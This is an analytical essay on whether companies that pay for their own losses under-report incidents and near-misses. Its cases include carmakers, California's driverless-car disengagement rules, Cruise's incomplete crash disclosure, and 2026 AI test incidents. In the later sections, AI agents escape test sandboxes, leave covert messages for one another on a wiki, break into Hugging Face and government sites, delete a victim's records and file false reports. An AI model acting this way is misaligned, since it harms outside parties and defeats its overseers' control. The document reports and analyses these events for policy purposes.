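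Tesla's explanation is believable, and it matches premise 3. A company that volunteers to pay for a repair creates evidence against itself, so it tries to limit who can use that evidence. The agreement could keep owners away from the regulator even if Tesla didn't intend it to, because a driver who signs a confidentiality clause in return for a free repair may not know that it has exceptions. According to Fortune (2016), NHTSA's administrator said the agency had to find out whether such agreements had impeded complaints. That would be hard to establish, because the agency would have to find owners who never complained. Butzel's *NHTSA, Confidentiality Agreements, and the Current Regulatory Environment*, a law firm's guide for car companies, explains that the agency depends on owners' complaints to spot patterns.

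### BYD's promise to pay for parking accidents

In July 2025 the Chinese carmaker BYD promised to pay for accidents in China while its God's Eye driver-assistance system is parking a car. The owner contacts BYD's after-sales service instead of an insurer, so the accident doesn't raise the owner's premium.

This removes the cause of "bonus hunger", so an owner who would have hidden a scraped bumper from an insurer can take it to BYD free of charge. BYD should therefore learn about more parking accidents than insurers did, and it can compare each one with data from the car.

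Insurers will learn about fewer parking crashes. An insurer that covers many brands could notice that one company's parking system hits low bollards twice as often as another's. If every carmaker paid for these crashes itself, as BYD has promised to, no insurer would have enough claims to compare the systems, and each carmaker would know only its own record. Most of the missing claims would be for dents, though, because cars park at walking speed. BYD's promise would matter more for reporting if it covered motorway driving, where people would be hurt, although police would normally attend those crashes anyway.

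### What AI vendors promise

Between September and December 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to defend business customers against claims that an AI system's output infringed copyright. These indemnities usually have conditions about who must be told of a claim and who runs the defence.

Under OpenAI's business terms of November 2023, for example, a customer who wanted the indemnity had to give OpenAI prompt written notice of the claim, cooperate with the defence and preserve the relevant inputs and outputs. OpenAI had sole control of the defence and of any settlement, and needed the customer's consent to settle only if the settlement left the customer with liability or required it to make an admission. Microsoft's standard customer agreement likewise requires prompt notice and gives sole control to the company that pays.

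An insurer would ask for much the same, but here the notice goes to the company whose product caused the problem, and that company then decides how the dispute ends. A claim that reaches court is public, but a claimant who first sends a letter may settle confidentially before filing anything.

Confidentiality clauses in these contracts usually protect information that either side marks as confidential or that a reasonable person would treat as confidential, and they allow disclosures that the law requires. A customer can normally say that an agent deleted its files, but if the vendor explains why in confidence, the customer normally can't pass that explanation on to other customers with the same agent.

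Copyright indemnities hardly affect near-misses, because they apply only when a third party makes a claim. If an agent opens the wrong folder and nobody complains, the customer has no duty under the indemnity to tell the vendor. People whose records were in the folder aren't parties to the contract. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, for instance, are an agreement between Anthropic and the organisation that uses its services.

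Sellers reported that Anthropic's prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, which set no limit on what the company might have to pay. Suppose a customer pays a vendor $2 million a year and has an uncapped copyright indemnity. If a publisher wins $30 million from the customer over text that the AI produced, the vendor pays all of it. But if the vendor's AI agent destroys records worth $30 million to the customer, the usual cap of one year's fees limits the vendor's payment to $2 million.

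A customer that loses $30 million is much worse off if the vendor's liability is capped at $2 million than if the vendor pays in full, but outsiders are more likely to hear about the failure. The cap leaves $28 million unpaid, so the customer will notify its own insurer, warn its shareholders or sue. If the vendor paid the full $30 million, the customer would no longer have those reasons to disclose the loss. A liability cap may therefore do more for public knowledge of AI failures than a full warranty does.

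Some sellers also promise that an AI system will perform. Since 2018 the reinsurer Munich Re has sold cover, called aiSure, for AI companies that guarantee their systems' accuracy. In 2023 the Canadian company Armilla began selling warranties for AI products, backed by outside insurers. In both cases someone other than the seller assesses the system before covering it, which isn't required when the seller funds its own warranty.

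Charging only for success works like a limited warranty. Intercom, a customer-service software company, launched its Fin agent at 99 cents for each conversation the agent resolved, so Intercom lost the fee when the agent failed. The billing records show every unresolved conversation. But if the agent reads another person's account while finding the right answer, Intercom still collects the fee, and the near-miss appears in those records as a success.

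### One agent error under four contracts

In a hypothetical case, an agent pays invoices for a furniture maker. A forged email says that a timber supplier has changed its bank, and the agent sends $4 million to thieves. The bank freezes the transfer the next morning and recovers all but $60,000. The event is an incident because $60,000 was lost, and also a near-miss because the loss could have been $4 million.

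If the seller funds its own warranty, it pays the customer's $60,000 claim, and the customer has no loss left to claim on its own theft insurance. Premise 2 then holds more strongly than it did for an uninsured developer without a warranty, because the seller has no insurer to tell and the customer no longer needs to tell its own.

An outside insurer behind the warranty may not change this. If the insurer reimburses the seller only for losses above a $250,000 retention, the seller pays the $60,000 itself and may not have to report it. The insurer would have heard about a $4 million loss, but it may not hear about the event that nearly caused one. If the insurer instead pays every warranty claim from the first dollar, it hears about this one and can ask the other sellers it covers whether their agents accept new bank details by email.

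| Contract | Who pays the $60,000 | Outside insurer that hears of it | What that insurer learns about the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty funded by the seller | The seller | None | Nothing |
| Warranty insured above $250,000 | The seller | Probably none | Probably nothing |
| Warranty insured from the first dollar | The seller's insurer | The seller's | What the seller tells it |
| No warranty; customer's theft policy has a $25,000 retention | The customer pays $25,000 and its insurer $35,000 | The customer's | Little, because the customer can't see inside the agent |

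Even an insurer that pays from the first dollar may record the event as a $60,000 loss. It would recognise the near-miss only if its claim form required the amount the agent sent as well as the amount the customer lost.

Like Birch after the hospital near-miss, the seller with no insurer still has the strongest reason to fix the fault. The seller will probably make the agent phone suppliers before changing their bank details.

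The payment may leave one public trace, because American accounting rules require a listed company to publish how much it set aside for product warranties each year and how much it paid out. The company reports its payments as one total without giving their causes, and if the seller gives the furniture maker a $60,000 discount on its next bill instead of a warranty payment, the total may not include it.

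## Driverless cars and disputes over what must be reported

GM and Honda put mild labels on faults that their customers had already noticed. But a fault in a driverless car test may last two seconds, and often the only witness is the employee in the driver's seat. California has required companies to report these faults since 2014 and has published the reports. This has created a long public record of how companies interpreted a duty to report near-misses, and workplace injuries and warranty claims have no such record.

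### California's disengagement reports

Test cars usually carry a safety driver, who watches the road and can take the wheel. A disengagement happens when the system or the safety driver ends automated driving. If a car doesn't slow for a cyclist and the safety driver brakes, the disengagement is also a near-miss. If the driver takes over because the car is leaving the company's test area, that is a disengagement too, but nobody is in danger.

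The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* required a company to report a disengagement only if the company detected a failure of its technology or if safety required the driver to take control immediately. Every year the company sent the Department of Motor Vehicles a list of these disengagements, with the type of road, the cause in plain language, and whether a person or the system had ended automated driving. It also reported how many miles each car had driven itself each month.

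The California DMV published the lists, and journalists divided each company's miles by its disengagements. For 2020, The Robot Report ranked Waymo first, with one disengagement every 29,945 miles, and Cruise, then owned by General Motors, a close second, with one every 28,520. The DMV warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies", but for years they were almost the only figures anyone could compare.

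### How the same car can produce different counts

The company itself decided whether safety had required the driver to take over. A safety driver told to be cautious will often take over when the car would have coped. Google, whose car project became Waymo, described in its first report replaying takeovers in a simulator to see what the car would have done. This is sensible engineering, but the company running the simulator also benefits from a low count.

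Apple's figures from testing self-driving cars in California, given in AppleInsider's *Apple's self-driving vehicles disengage frequently by design, reveals letter to DMV*, show how much the reporting threshold matters. From April 2017 to June 2018 Apple counted every disengagement and recorded 40,198 by drivers and 36,359 by software in 24,604 miles, or about three a mile. From July 2018 it reported only "Important Disengagements", which might have led to a safety-related event or a traffic violation. It reported 28 in the next 56,135 miles, or one every 2,005 miles.

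Apple's takeover rate had apparently improved more than 6,000-fold over one summer. At the old rate, Apple would have reported about 175,000 takeovers over the later miles. Nearly all of the difference must come from the new reporting threshold.

Apple explained the change in a letter that the DMV published, so it did not hide the reclassification. The new threshold was arguably closer to the wording of the rule than the old one. MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019) noted that each company decided for itself which disengagements to report. Counting everything had led to a day of headlines calling Apple's self-driving cars the worst in the state.

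The count also depends on where a company drives. Suppose a car needs help once every 1,000 miles in a city and once every 20,000 miles on a motorway. Over 100,000 miles, a company that does 90% of its driving on motorways would report about 15 disengagements, or one every 6,900 miles. A company with the same car that does 90% in cities would report about 91, or one every 1,100. Readers couldn't correct for this, because companies gave the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles driven. Tests in other states, on private roads and in simulators didn't count.

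Sometimes a company changed its cars and its testing procedures at the same time. According to VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports*, Cruise reported 7,635 miles per disengagement in the first half of 2019 and 20,110 in the second, and credited the increase to both upgrades and new testing procedures. Outsiders had no way to tell how much each contributed.

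The California DMV was itself inconsistent about what the rule covered. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the rules it adopted in 2026 describes the old rule as requiring companies to report any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, but the old text was narrower. Both of Apple's readings were therefore defensible.

### Whether Tesla's software counts as automated

SAE International, an engineering body, sorts driving systems into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a person watches the road. From Level 3 upwards, the car does all the driving itself, at least in some conditions. California's testing rules start at Level 3, so a company whose cars are below that level has nothing to report under them.

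Tesla sells driver-assistance software called Autopilot and a more advanced version called Full Self-Driving (FSD), which customers use on public roads. In December 2020, a Tesla lawyer told the DMV that "neither Autopilot nor FSD Capability is an autonomous system", Carscoops reported. A letter from the previous month listed things the FSD test version couldn't recognise or respond to, including emergency vehicles and construction zones, according to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021). Tesla also said the final release would stay at Level 2.

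Reuters' *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits* (2026) found from state records that Tesla logged no autonomous test miles in California in 2025, for the sixth year in a row, although its chief executive, Elon Musk, had repeatedly promised a driverless taxi service there.

Tesla had a good case under the legal definition, because its drivers had to keep watching the road. According to DMV notes of a 2021 meeting, quoted by International Business Times, moving above Level 2 would require one or two million miles per driver intervention, and Tesla was nowhere near that. But a Waymo test car with a safety driver also has a person watching the road. The difference is that Waymo was openly trying to remove that person, while Tesla told the DMV one thing and its customers another. The Los Angeles Times article *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated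 self-driving capability* (2021) reported that safety experts wanted someone to end Tesla's "word games and rule-skirting".

In December 2025 the California DMV ruled that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and broke state law (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*). Tesla made changes in February 2026 to avoid a suspension. The case concerned advertising, so it didn't oblige Tesla to file disengagement reports.

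At Level 2 the driver remains responsible, so the driver's insurer usually pays for a crash, whereas the maker of a driverless car can expect to pay itself. Tesla avoided the reports because its system was classified as Level 2, which also left most of the losses with its customers. This is the opposite of what the argument predicts. There are exceptions, such as the roughly $243 million that a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay in August 2025 over a fatal crash with Autopilot engaged. But avoiding permits, paid safety drivers and public counts is reason enough for a company to prefer Level 2, whoever pays for crashes.

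### Objections to the metric

Cruise and the start-up Aurora complained that disengagements were a poor measure of technical progress, according to MacDailyNews' *Self-driving vehicle developers complain California test data may mislead* (2020). One founder called the reports "woefully inadequate", according to Fenwick's *Autonomous vehicle reporting data is driving AV innovation right off the road*, and Waymo tweeted that the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into its technology.

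Waymo had earlier used its disengagement rate to promote its progress. In *Accelerating pace of learning* (2017), it advertised a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 safety-related disengagements per thousand miles, and Waymo (2019) announced a further fall to 0.09. In the 2019 figures, Cruise had nearly caught up, with 12,221 miles per disengagement to Waymo's 13,219 (Claims Journal, 2020). Waymo's objection to the metric was sound, but it may have turned against the metric because it was no longer far ahead.

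Independent critics also found fault with California's disengagement reports. Francesca Favarò and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous vehicles' disengagements*, described the filings from 2014 to 2017 as fragmented and identified several shortcomings in the regulations. The Brad Ideas blog post *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* complained that "different teams report different things". Ranking teams by fewest disengagements could also make testing more dangerous if it made safety drivers hesitate to take the wheel.

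Automotive Testing Technology International quoted the campaign group Consumer Watchdog defending the reports as "a window into the state of self-driving technology". Without the reports, the public would have known nothing about most of these events. The count was flawed, but it showed that Waymo's technology was years ahead of a struggling newcomer's.

Publicity explains this dispute better than insurance does. When a safety driver takes over and prevents a crash, nobody files a claim, so neither an insured company nor a self-insured one pays anything. But a high count of takeovers could embarrass either company in front of investors. Mark Harris's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* summarized the 2016 filings as a failure "about every 3 hours". Any company that had told its safety drivers to be careful would have disliked that publicity.

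### What California requires now

California adopted new rules on April 28, 2026, that replace disengagement reports with several narrower measures. Companies testing cars must report on most of these measures monthly, even when nothing happened, so the DMV no longer has to guess what a missing report means. The reporting requirements began 120 days after the rules took effect, or in late August if the rules took effect on the day of adoption. The Teamsters union has sued over the parts that allow driverless heavy trucks.

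| What a company testing cars reports | What triggers a report | What the company still judges |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A safety driver takes over because a malfunction stops the system driving reliably | Whether there was a malfunction |
| Hard braking | The car loses at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for half a second or more, where the speed limit is at least 35 mph | Almost nothing |
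| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it | Very little |
| Mileage | Every month, for each car | Nothing |

California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires companies to report system failures "irrespective of the results of simulations", but companies can still disagree about what counts as a malfunction. Suppose a car misjudges a cyclist's speed and the safety driver takes over. If every sensor and program worked as its engineers intended, one company may call this a malfunction and another may call it ordinary driving that the safety driver corrected.

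The braking rule is harder to get around because a sensor in the car determines whether an event counts. This makes it a rare legal definition of a near-miss that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what could have happened. It still misses some events, because most streets in San Francisco have a limit below 35 mph and a car that doesn't detect a pedestrian won't brake. The DMV also dropped a plan to make companies explain each braking event, because it thought this would be too burdensome. It will therefore receive many braking records with few explanations, although it can ask about any event.

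The new definition of an autonomous vehicle includes vehicles "designed with the goal" of reaching Level 3 or above. The DMV may use demonstrations, other regulators' reports and the media to classify a vehicle. A company's letter about its own software no longer clearly settles the classification, and an executive's public promises might count against the company.

### Crash reports to the federal regulator

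In June 2021 NHTSA issued a standing order requiring companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance, so Tesla's Level 2 label didn't exempt it. Companies had to report the most serious crashes within a day of learning about them.

A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it began. Otherwise, if the system switched itself off just before impact, a company could truthfully say that a person was driving. In 2022 NHTSA found that in a group of crashes at emergency scenes, Autopilot gave up control on average less than a second before the first impact. At 65 mph a car covers more than half a mile in 30 seconds, so the window also includes some crashes the system did nothing to cause. Tesla's published safety statistics use a five-second window, or about 480 feet at that speed.

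The 2025 amendment to NHTSA's crash-reporting order, which took effect that June, gave companies five days to report serious crashes. It also ended the requirement to report Level 2 crashes in which a car needed towing but nobody went to hospital, no airbag opened and the car hit no pedestrian or cyclist. For example, companies no longer have to report a Tesla wrecking a front wheel on a kerb. Anyone who compares figures from before and after June 2025 may mistake the effect of this change for safer driving. California's new rules require companies to send the DMV copies of their federal crash reports, and keep the 2025 version of the order in force in the state even if NHTSA withdraws it.

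Companies that record more also report more. In NHTSA's first release of the data, in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 reported Level 2 crashes. Tesla had many cars using the software, and they sent it crash data automatically, whereas other carmakers often learned about a crash only if a customer complained. NHTSA warned readers not to rank companies by these totals, which were also not adjusted for the number of vehicles or miles driven.

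Even so, Tesla reported some crashes late. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla reports that had arrived several months or more after the crashes. Most were due within one or five days of Tesla learning about the crash. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Honda had given a similar explanation for its missing claims, and both explanations may be true. Late reports matter most when a regulator wants to inspect the car.

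Companies may also ask NHTSA to withhold parts of a report as confidential business information, including the description of what happened. Tesla has routinely done this, while Waymo has let the public read its descriptions. In 2025 Tesla asked a federal court to reject the *Washington Post*'s request for more of its crash data, arguing that competitors could use it. That argument concerns rivals and publicity, so a fully insured company could make it too. San Francisco officials have also criticised both Waymo and Cruise for trying to keep basic operating data confidential, according to Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023).

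### What Cruise left out

On the night of October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but ran over her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a collision with the side of the car, so the taxi tried to pull over to the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet at around 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

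Cruise's staff worked out what had happened within hours. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on October 3. At those meetings, Cruise's representatives played a video over an unreliable internet connection and didn't mention the dragging aloud, because they had planned on relying on the video to show it. Cruise also showed journalists footage that ended at the first impact.

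The DMV said it had seen the video only up to the first stop. It learned about the second movement from another government agency and received the full footage ten days later. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video. But its written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging, and a poor connection can't explain that omission.

On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing both the danger of its cars and its misrepresentation of safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December it dismissed nine other leaders and cut about a quarter of its workforce. The fines came later:

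| Authority | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission, 2024 | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash |
| NHTSA, September 2024 | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports under the standing order |
| US Department of Justice, November 2024 | $500,000 | A false report intended to influence a federal investigation |

Cruise's fines came to about $2.1 million, and the injured woman's settlement was reportedly between $8 million and $12 million. Losing its permits cost Cruise far more than either. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company.

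Cruise could not have saved much on the injury claim by staying silent. The woman knew that a car had dragged her, firefighters had freed her from under it, and the taxi's cameras had filmed everything. As the hospital example would put it, the chance of discovery was close to 100%. Quinn Emanuel blamed the poor reporting on poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Cruise was expanding quickly and depended on public approval, and its managers were preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed its car for the first collision. Cruise clearly recorded the accident well and reported it badly, but the case is weak evidence that companies conceal accidents because they pay for their own losses.

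### Insurance and the count of claims

To test cars in California, a company must show that it can pay $5 million in damages. It can do this with insurance, a bond from a surety company that guarantees payment, or a certificate of self-insurance. The reporting duties are the same in each case, as they were for Missouri employers. Comparing the reports of companies that chose different options would test the argument directly, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison. It might not reveal much, because there are only a few dozen companies and they all drive in different places.

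Insurance claims measure crashes better than disengagement reports do. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024) compared liability claims against Waymo with those against human drivers. People make liability claims when they think someone else should pay for their injury or damage. The researchers worked for Waymo and for Swiss Re, a reinsurer that sees claims from many insurers. Their human benchmark drew on more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles, adjusted to the postal districts where Waymo's cars drove.

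| Over 25.3 million Waymo miles | Claims expected from human drivers | Claims against Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 78 | 9 | 88% |
| Bodily injury | 26 | 2 | 92% |

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, even though two injury claims is a small number. If Waymo's true rate would produce seven claims on average over that distance, it would see two or fewer only about 3% of the time, and seven is still far below 26. Compared with drivers of recent car models, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Both injury claims were still open, and others could have arrived later. Waymo staff also helped write the study, though it would be hard for them to have invented an effect this large.

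Waymo can't reduce its count of claims by describing a dented door as a customer inconvenience, because the door's owner asks for money and often has an insurer that keeps its own file. The claim exists whether Waymo has insurance or pays from its own funds, so claimants do more than Waymo's insurer to keep the count accurate. An outside insurer or reinsurer also classifies claims against many companies in the same way.

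A company can still influence its claims record. It can pay for damage before anyone files a claim, as Tesla did with its goodwill repairs, or dispute who was at fault. If a driverless car brakes hard for a plastic bag and the driver behind runs into it, that driver's insurer will probably have to pay, and the claim won't count against the driverless car. California's new braking reports should include this event if it happens on a faster road.

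Claims also leave out nearly every near-miss. In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*), after its taxis had driven through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The DMV can impose such a ban before anyone is injured. A taxi that drives through a closed lane and hits nothing produces no claim. It may not appear in the new monthly reports either, because it has no safety driver to take over and may not brake hard or get stuck. The DMV would have to hear about it from a police officer, a member of the public or Waymo, and Waymo now knows that such reports can get it barred from freeways.

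## What AI companies disclosed about their own incidents in 2026

Only a developer's staff can see the computers on which it tests an AI model, whereas a taxi that drives through a closed lane has witnesses. In 2026 several tests reached the open internet, and OpenAI and Anthropic had to decide what to tell outsiders. Both companies pay for most large losses themselves, so if premise 3 is right and silence saves money, we would expect them to have kept quiet whenever they could.

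### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's models escaped the environment where the company was testing how well they could exploit security flaws, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks. The dates come from OpenAI's August 26 technical report.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff knew | Outsiders they told, by OpenAI's account |
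|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw models leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission | None |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged odd network traffic; the staff on call traced it to a test and advised that the test could continue | None |
| July 5 | An unauthorised user had administrator control of an internal server | JFrog, which makes the server's software, about a flaw in it (July 6) |
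| July 17 | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | Hugging Face, as a customer worried about its own data |
| July 20 | The models' files contained Hugging Face credentials | Hugging Face, then the public (July 21) |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, attributed the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system" but did not connect it with OpenAI. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI apparently did not know that its models had attacked another company until that announcement.

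OpenAI told the public within a day of making the connection, but it could hardly have kept the incident secret. Hugging Face had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation and had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found. The chance of discovery, *q* in the hospital example, was close to 100%, as it was for Cruise. The announcement is therefore weak evidence against premise 3.

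OpenAI's disclosure was also incomplete. OpenAI (2026) called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident" and wrote that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". That was true of an alert on July 19, but the company did not mention the May sighting, the June alert or the July 5 incident. In August, it described earlier events, first at the Black Hat security conference and then in the technical report. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted how much Hugging Face, the victim, had published by late July with how little OpenAI had.

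OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident were not aware of the models' messages or what they meant. It also conceded in the technical report that such conduct by models did not always fit its categories of safety and security incidents. This is believable. Staff found a compromised server and repaired it. They could have overlooked the more alarming fact, that the models had got past a barrier, without anyone choosing a milder label for it.

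### The German wiki

Another OpenAI episode is harder to explain that way. On September 4, *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026) reported about 18,000 posts by AI agents on a nearly disused German programming wiki. The agents had swapped answers there while doing timed web searches, mostly between late May and late June. They were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it. OpenAI confirmed the activity, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026).

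The researchers believe OpenAI already knew about the agents' posts on the wiki. Addresses linked to the company first visited the wiki on June 21, the posts almost stopped the next day, and 33 such addresses visited on June 26. If the researchers are right, outsiders made the incident public about ten weeks after OpenAI discovered it.

Reuters, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), reported from unnamed sources that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks and kept it quiet. The sources also said that people inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged a wider investigation, according to tbreak.

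The visits don't show how senior the visitors were, so a few engineers may have stopped the agents and told nobody above them. That is a weaker explanation for why OpenAI's August 26 report did not mention the wiki, because the company was writing at length that month about agents leaving messages for one another and had good reason to ask its staff for other examples. On July 28, the company had written that it knew of no other activity of comparable "severity or scale". That statement may still have been true, because the agents had misused the site without taking over its servers.

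OpenAI had the same insurance throughout, so insurance can't explain why it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in within a day but left others to report the wiki posts. The chance of discovery could explain it, since Hugging Face was already investigating, whereas the only outsider known to have noticed the wiki posts was an administrator who was deleting them. But the break-in was also much more serious, and a company might decide in good faith that posts on an old wiki weren't worth announcing.

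### Near-misses in public logs

Within days, other researchers had identified at least 12 more websites that the agents had used, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. On September 23 the research organisation Transluce published the results of searching urlquery.net, which scans web addresses and keeps a public record of the scans. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found that agents had used the service to get around their restrictions as early as March 6, with weaker evidence from November 2025.

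In May and June, the agents tried to break into three providers of public data, including an Australian government health agency, while doing ordinary look-ups. None of the attempts appears to have succeeded, so they count as near-misses. The researchers linked two of them to the agents on the German wiki, but the origin of the third is less certain. On the day the researchers published, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI's agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement.

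A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) also reported failed attempts against the US Department of Education and Canada's national library. Asymmetric Security, a forensics start-up, counted 55 sites from which OpenAI's agents had taken data, most of it public, between March and September 20 (Smalley, 2026, *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*).

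Premise 4 holds that nothing else fills the gap an insurer leaves. In this case, two non-profits and a start-up filled some of it, though they had no duty to. Two of the nine people behind Transluce's first report work at the start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, but they learned about the agents from a public log, not a client. All of these researchers relied on traces the agents had left on somebody else's website, so they could not have found an attempt that a company's own safeguards stopped. They also found the March activity more than six months late.

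### Anthropic's review and its changing description

Anthropic's disclosure is the best evidence against premise 3. On July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had found six runs in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. An outside partner had built the tests, and a setup mistake had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic notified the organisations on July 27 and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic disclosed the incidents even though the earliest dated from April and the chance of discovery had been low for three months.

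Anthropic at first described the events fairly mildly, as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that people had set up the tests badly and the models had not misbehaved much. The difference matters commercially because a faulty test can be repaired, while a fault in the model may also affect customers who use it. By August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a security failure together with two faults in the models.

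In September Anthropic went further and called the models' actions misaligned. It had originally accepted the models' statements that they thought they were in a simulation. But when it reran one model with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on. Anthropic wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims in July. In the September assessment, it also reported that one model had deleted a victim's records, which the July account did not include.

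Unlike GM's reclassification, this one went from a milder label to a harsher one, and Anthropic made it publicly within six weeks. Anthropic could still have acted out of self-interest, because METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was about to examine the same transcripts, and a company that expects an outsider to correct its account does better to correct it first.

While gathering transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January, that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A company that feared its investigation would create liability, as Arlen described, would not have searched so widely. But the case fits less well with Shavell's prediction that a firm paying for its own accidents will find out about its risks. The January transcripts had gone unexamined for seven months until a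 competitor's accident prompted a search, and Anthropic wrote that it had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the fact.

Anthropic also raised its assessment of the risk from its models in February from "very low" to "low" after finding that it had run 133 million conversations with contractors without its bioweapons filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

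### Twenty visa applications

In October Anthropic disclosed that, during tests, its models had filed 20 visa applications on a US government website and sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about a murder. The company rated these events less severe than the break-ins, briefed the White House and notified each agency, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

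EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one visa application to May and 19 to August. No official had processed any of them when Anthropic found them. This illustrates why near-misses are worth recording, since anyone who had spotted the May application could have prevented the other 19.

An insured developer might never have told its insurer about the visa form, because few companies would expect to be sued over one. Anthropic told the public, but it did so about a week after Transluce and Asymmetric had published lists of government websites that AI agents had visited, when more researchers were searching the logs. The White House responded to the disclosure with a reporting mandate, which will also burden Anthropic's competitors (Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

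### The AI Security Institute's count

On July 28, the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, noticed unusual data leaving its research systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that day, Out-Law reported, and published its findings on August 4.

In 10 of AISI's 122 test runs (about 8%), an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, quotes a breakdown of 19 actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. Anthropic's July review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs (about 0.004%).

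The two rates, nearly 2,000-fold apart, measure different things. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and counted every unauthorised action, while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins. All of the attempts in AISI's tests failed, according to its technical paper, quoted by Willison, so AISI would have had nothing to report under Anthropic's July threshold.

AISI published 19 near-misses within a week, and the British government generally pays for its own losses instead of buying insurance. But AISI, like the veterans' hospital in Lexington, faces unusually little risk in being honest about its near-misses. It has no customers or shareholders, and its job is to find out what models do wrong.

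### Other reasons to disclose

Anthropic was preparing for its share sale, and investors can sue over important facts that a prospectus leaves out. In an invented example, announcing the break-ins would cost $20 million in legal work and lost sales, and being caught after staying silent would cost $60 million. Silence would then save money on average if the chance of being caught were below one in three. If investors had bought shares without knowing about the break-ins, being caught might cost $1 billion, and silence would save money only if the chance were below 2%. A share sale can therefore make a company disclose events that it would otherwise have had good reason to keep secret.

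Timing also helped, because a company that admits to break-ins nine days after a competitor attracts less blame than the first. Anthropic's July report listed ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's. Out-Law noted suggestions that the incidents were a stunt to show how powerful the models were. That seems unlikely for the break-ins, which left Anthropic with victims to compensate or placate, but a developer may well lose less by admitting that its model is dangerously capable than a carmaker does by admitting that its airbags fail.

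Some disclosures may have been legally required (see the section on current law). Fortune reported that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, asked whether OpenAI had answered the European Union while stonewalling Congress. If so, that would suggest that companies answer authorities that can compel them to.

The record doesn't show whether companies disclosed incidents for these reasons or because they honestly wanted to warn others. All the largest developers have roughly the same limited cover, so comparing them can't show how better insurance would have changed what they disclosed.

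### What a hidden near-miss would look like

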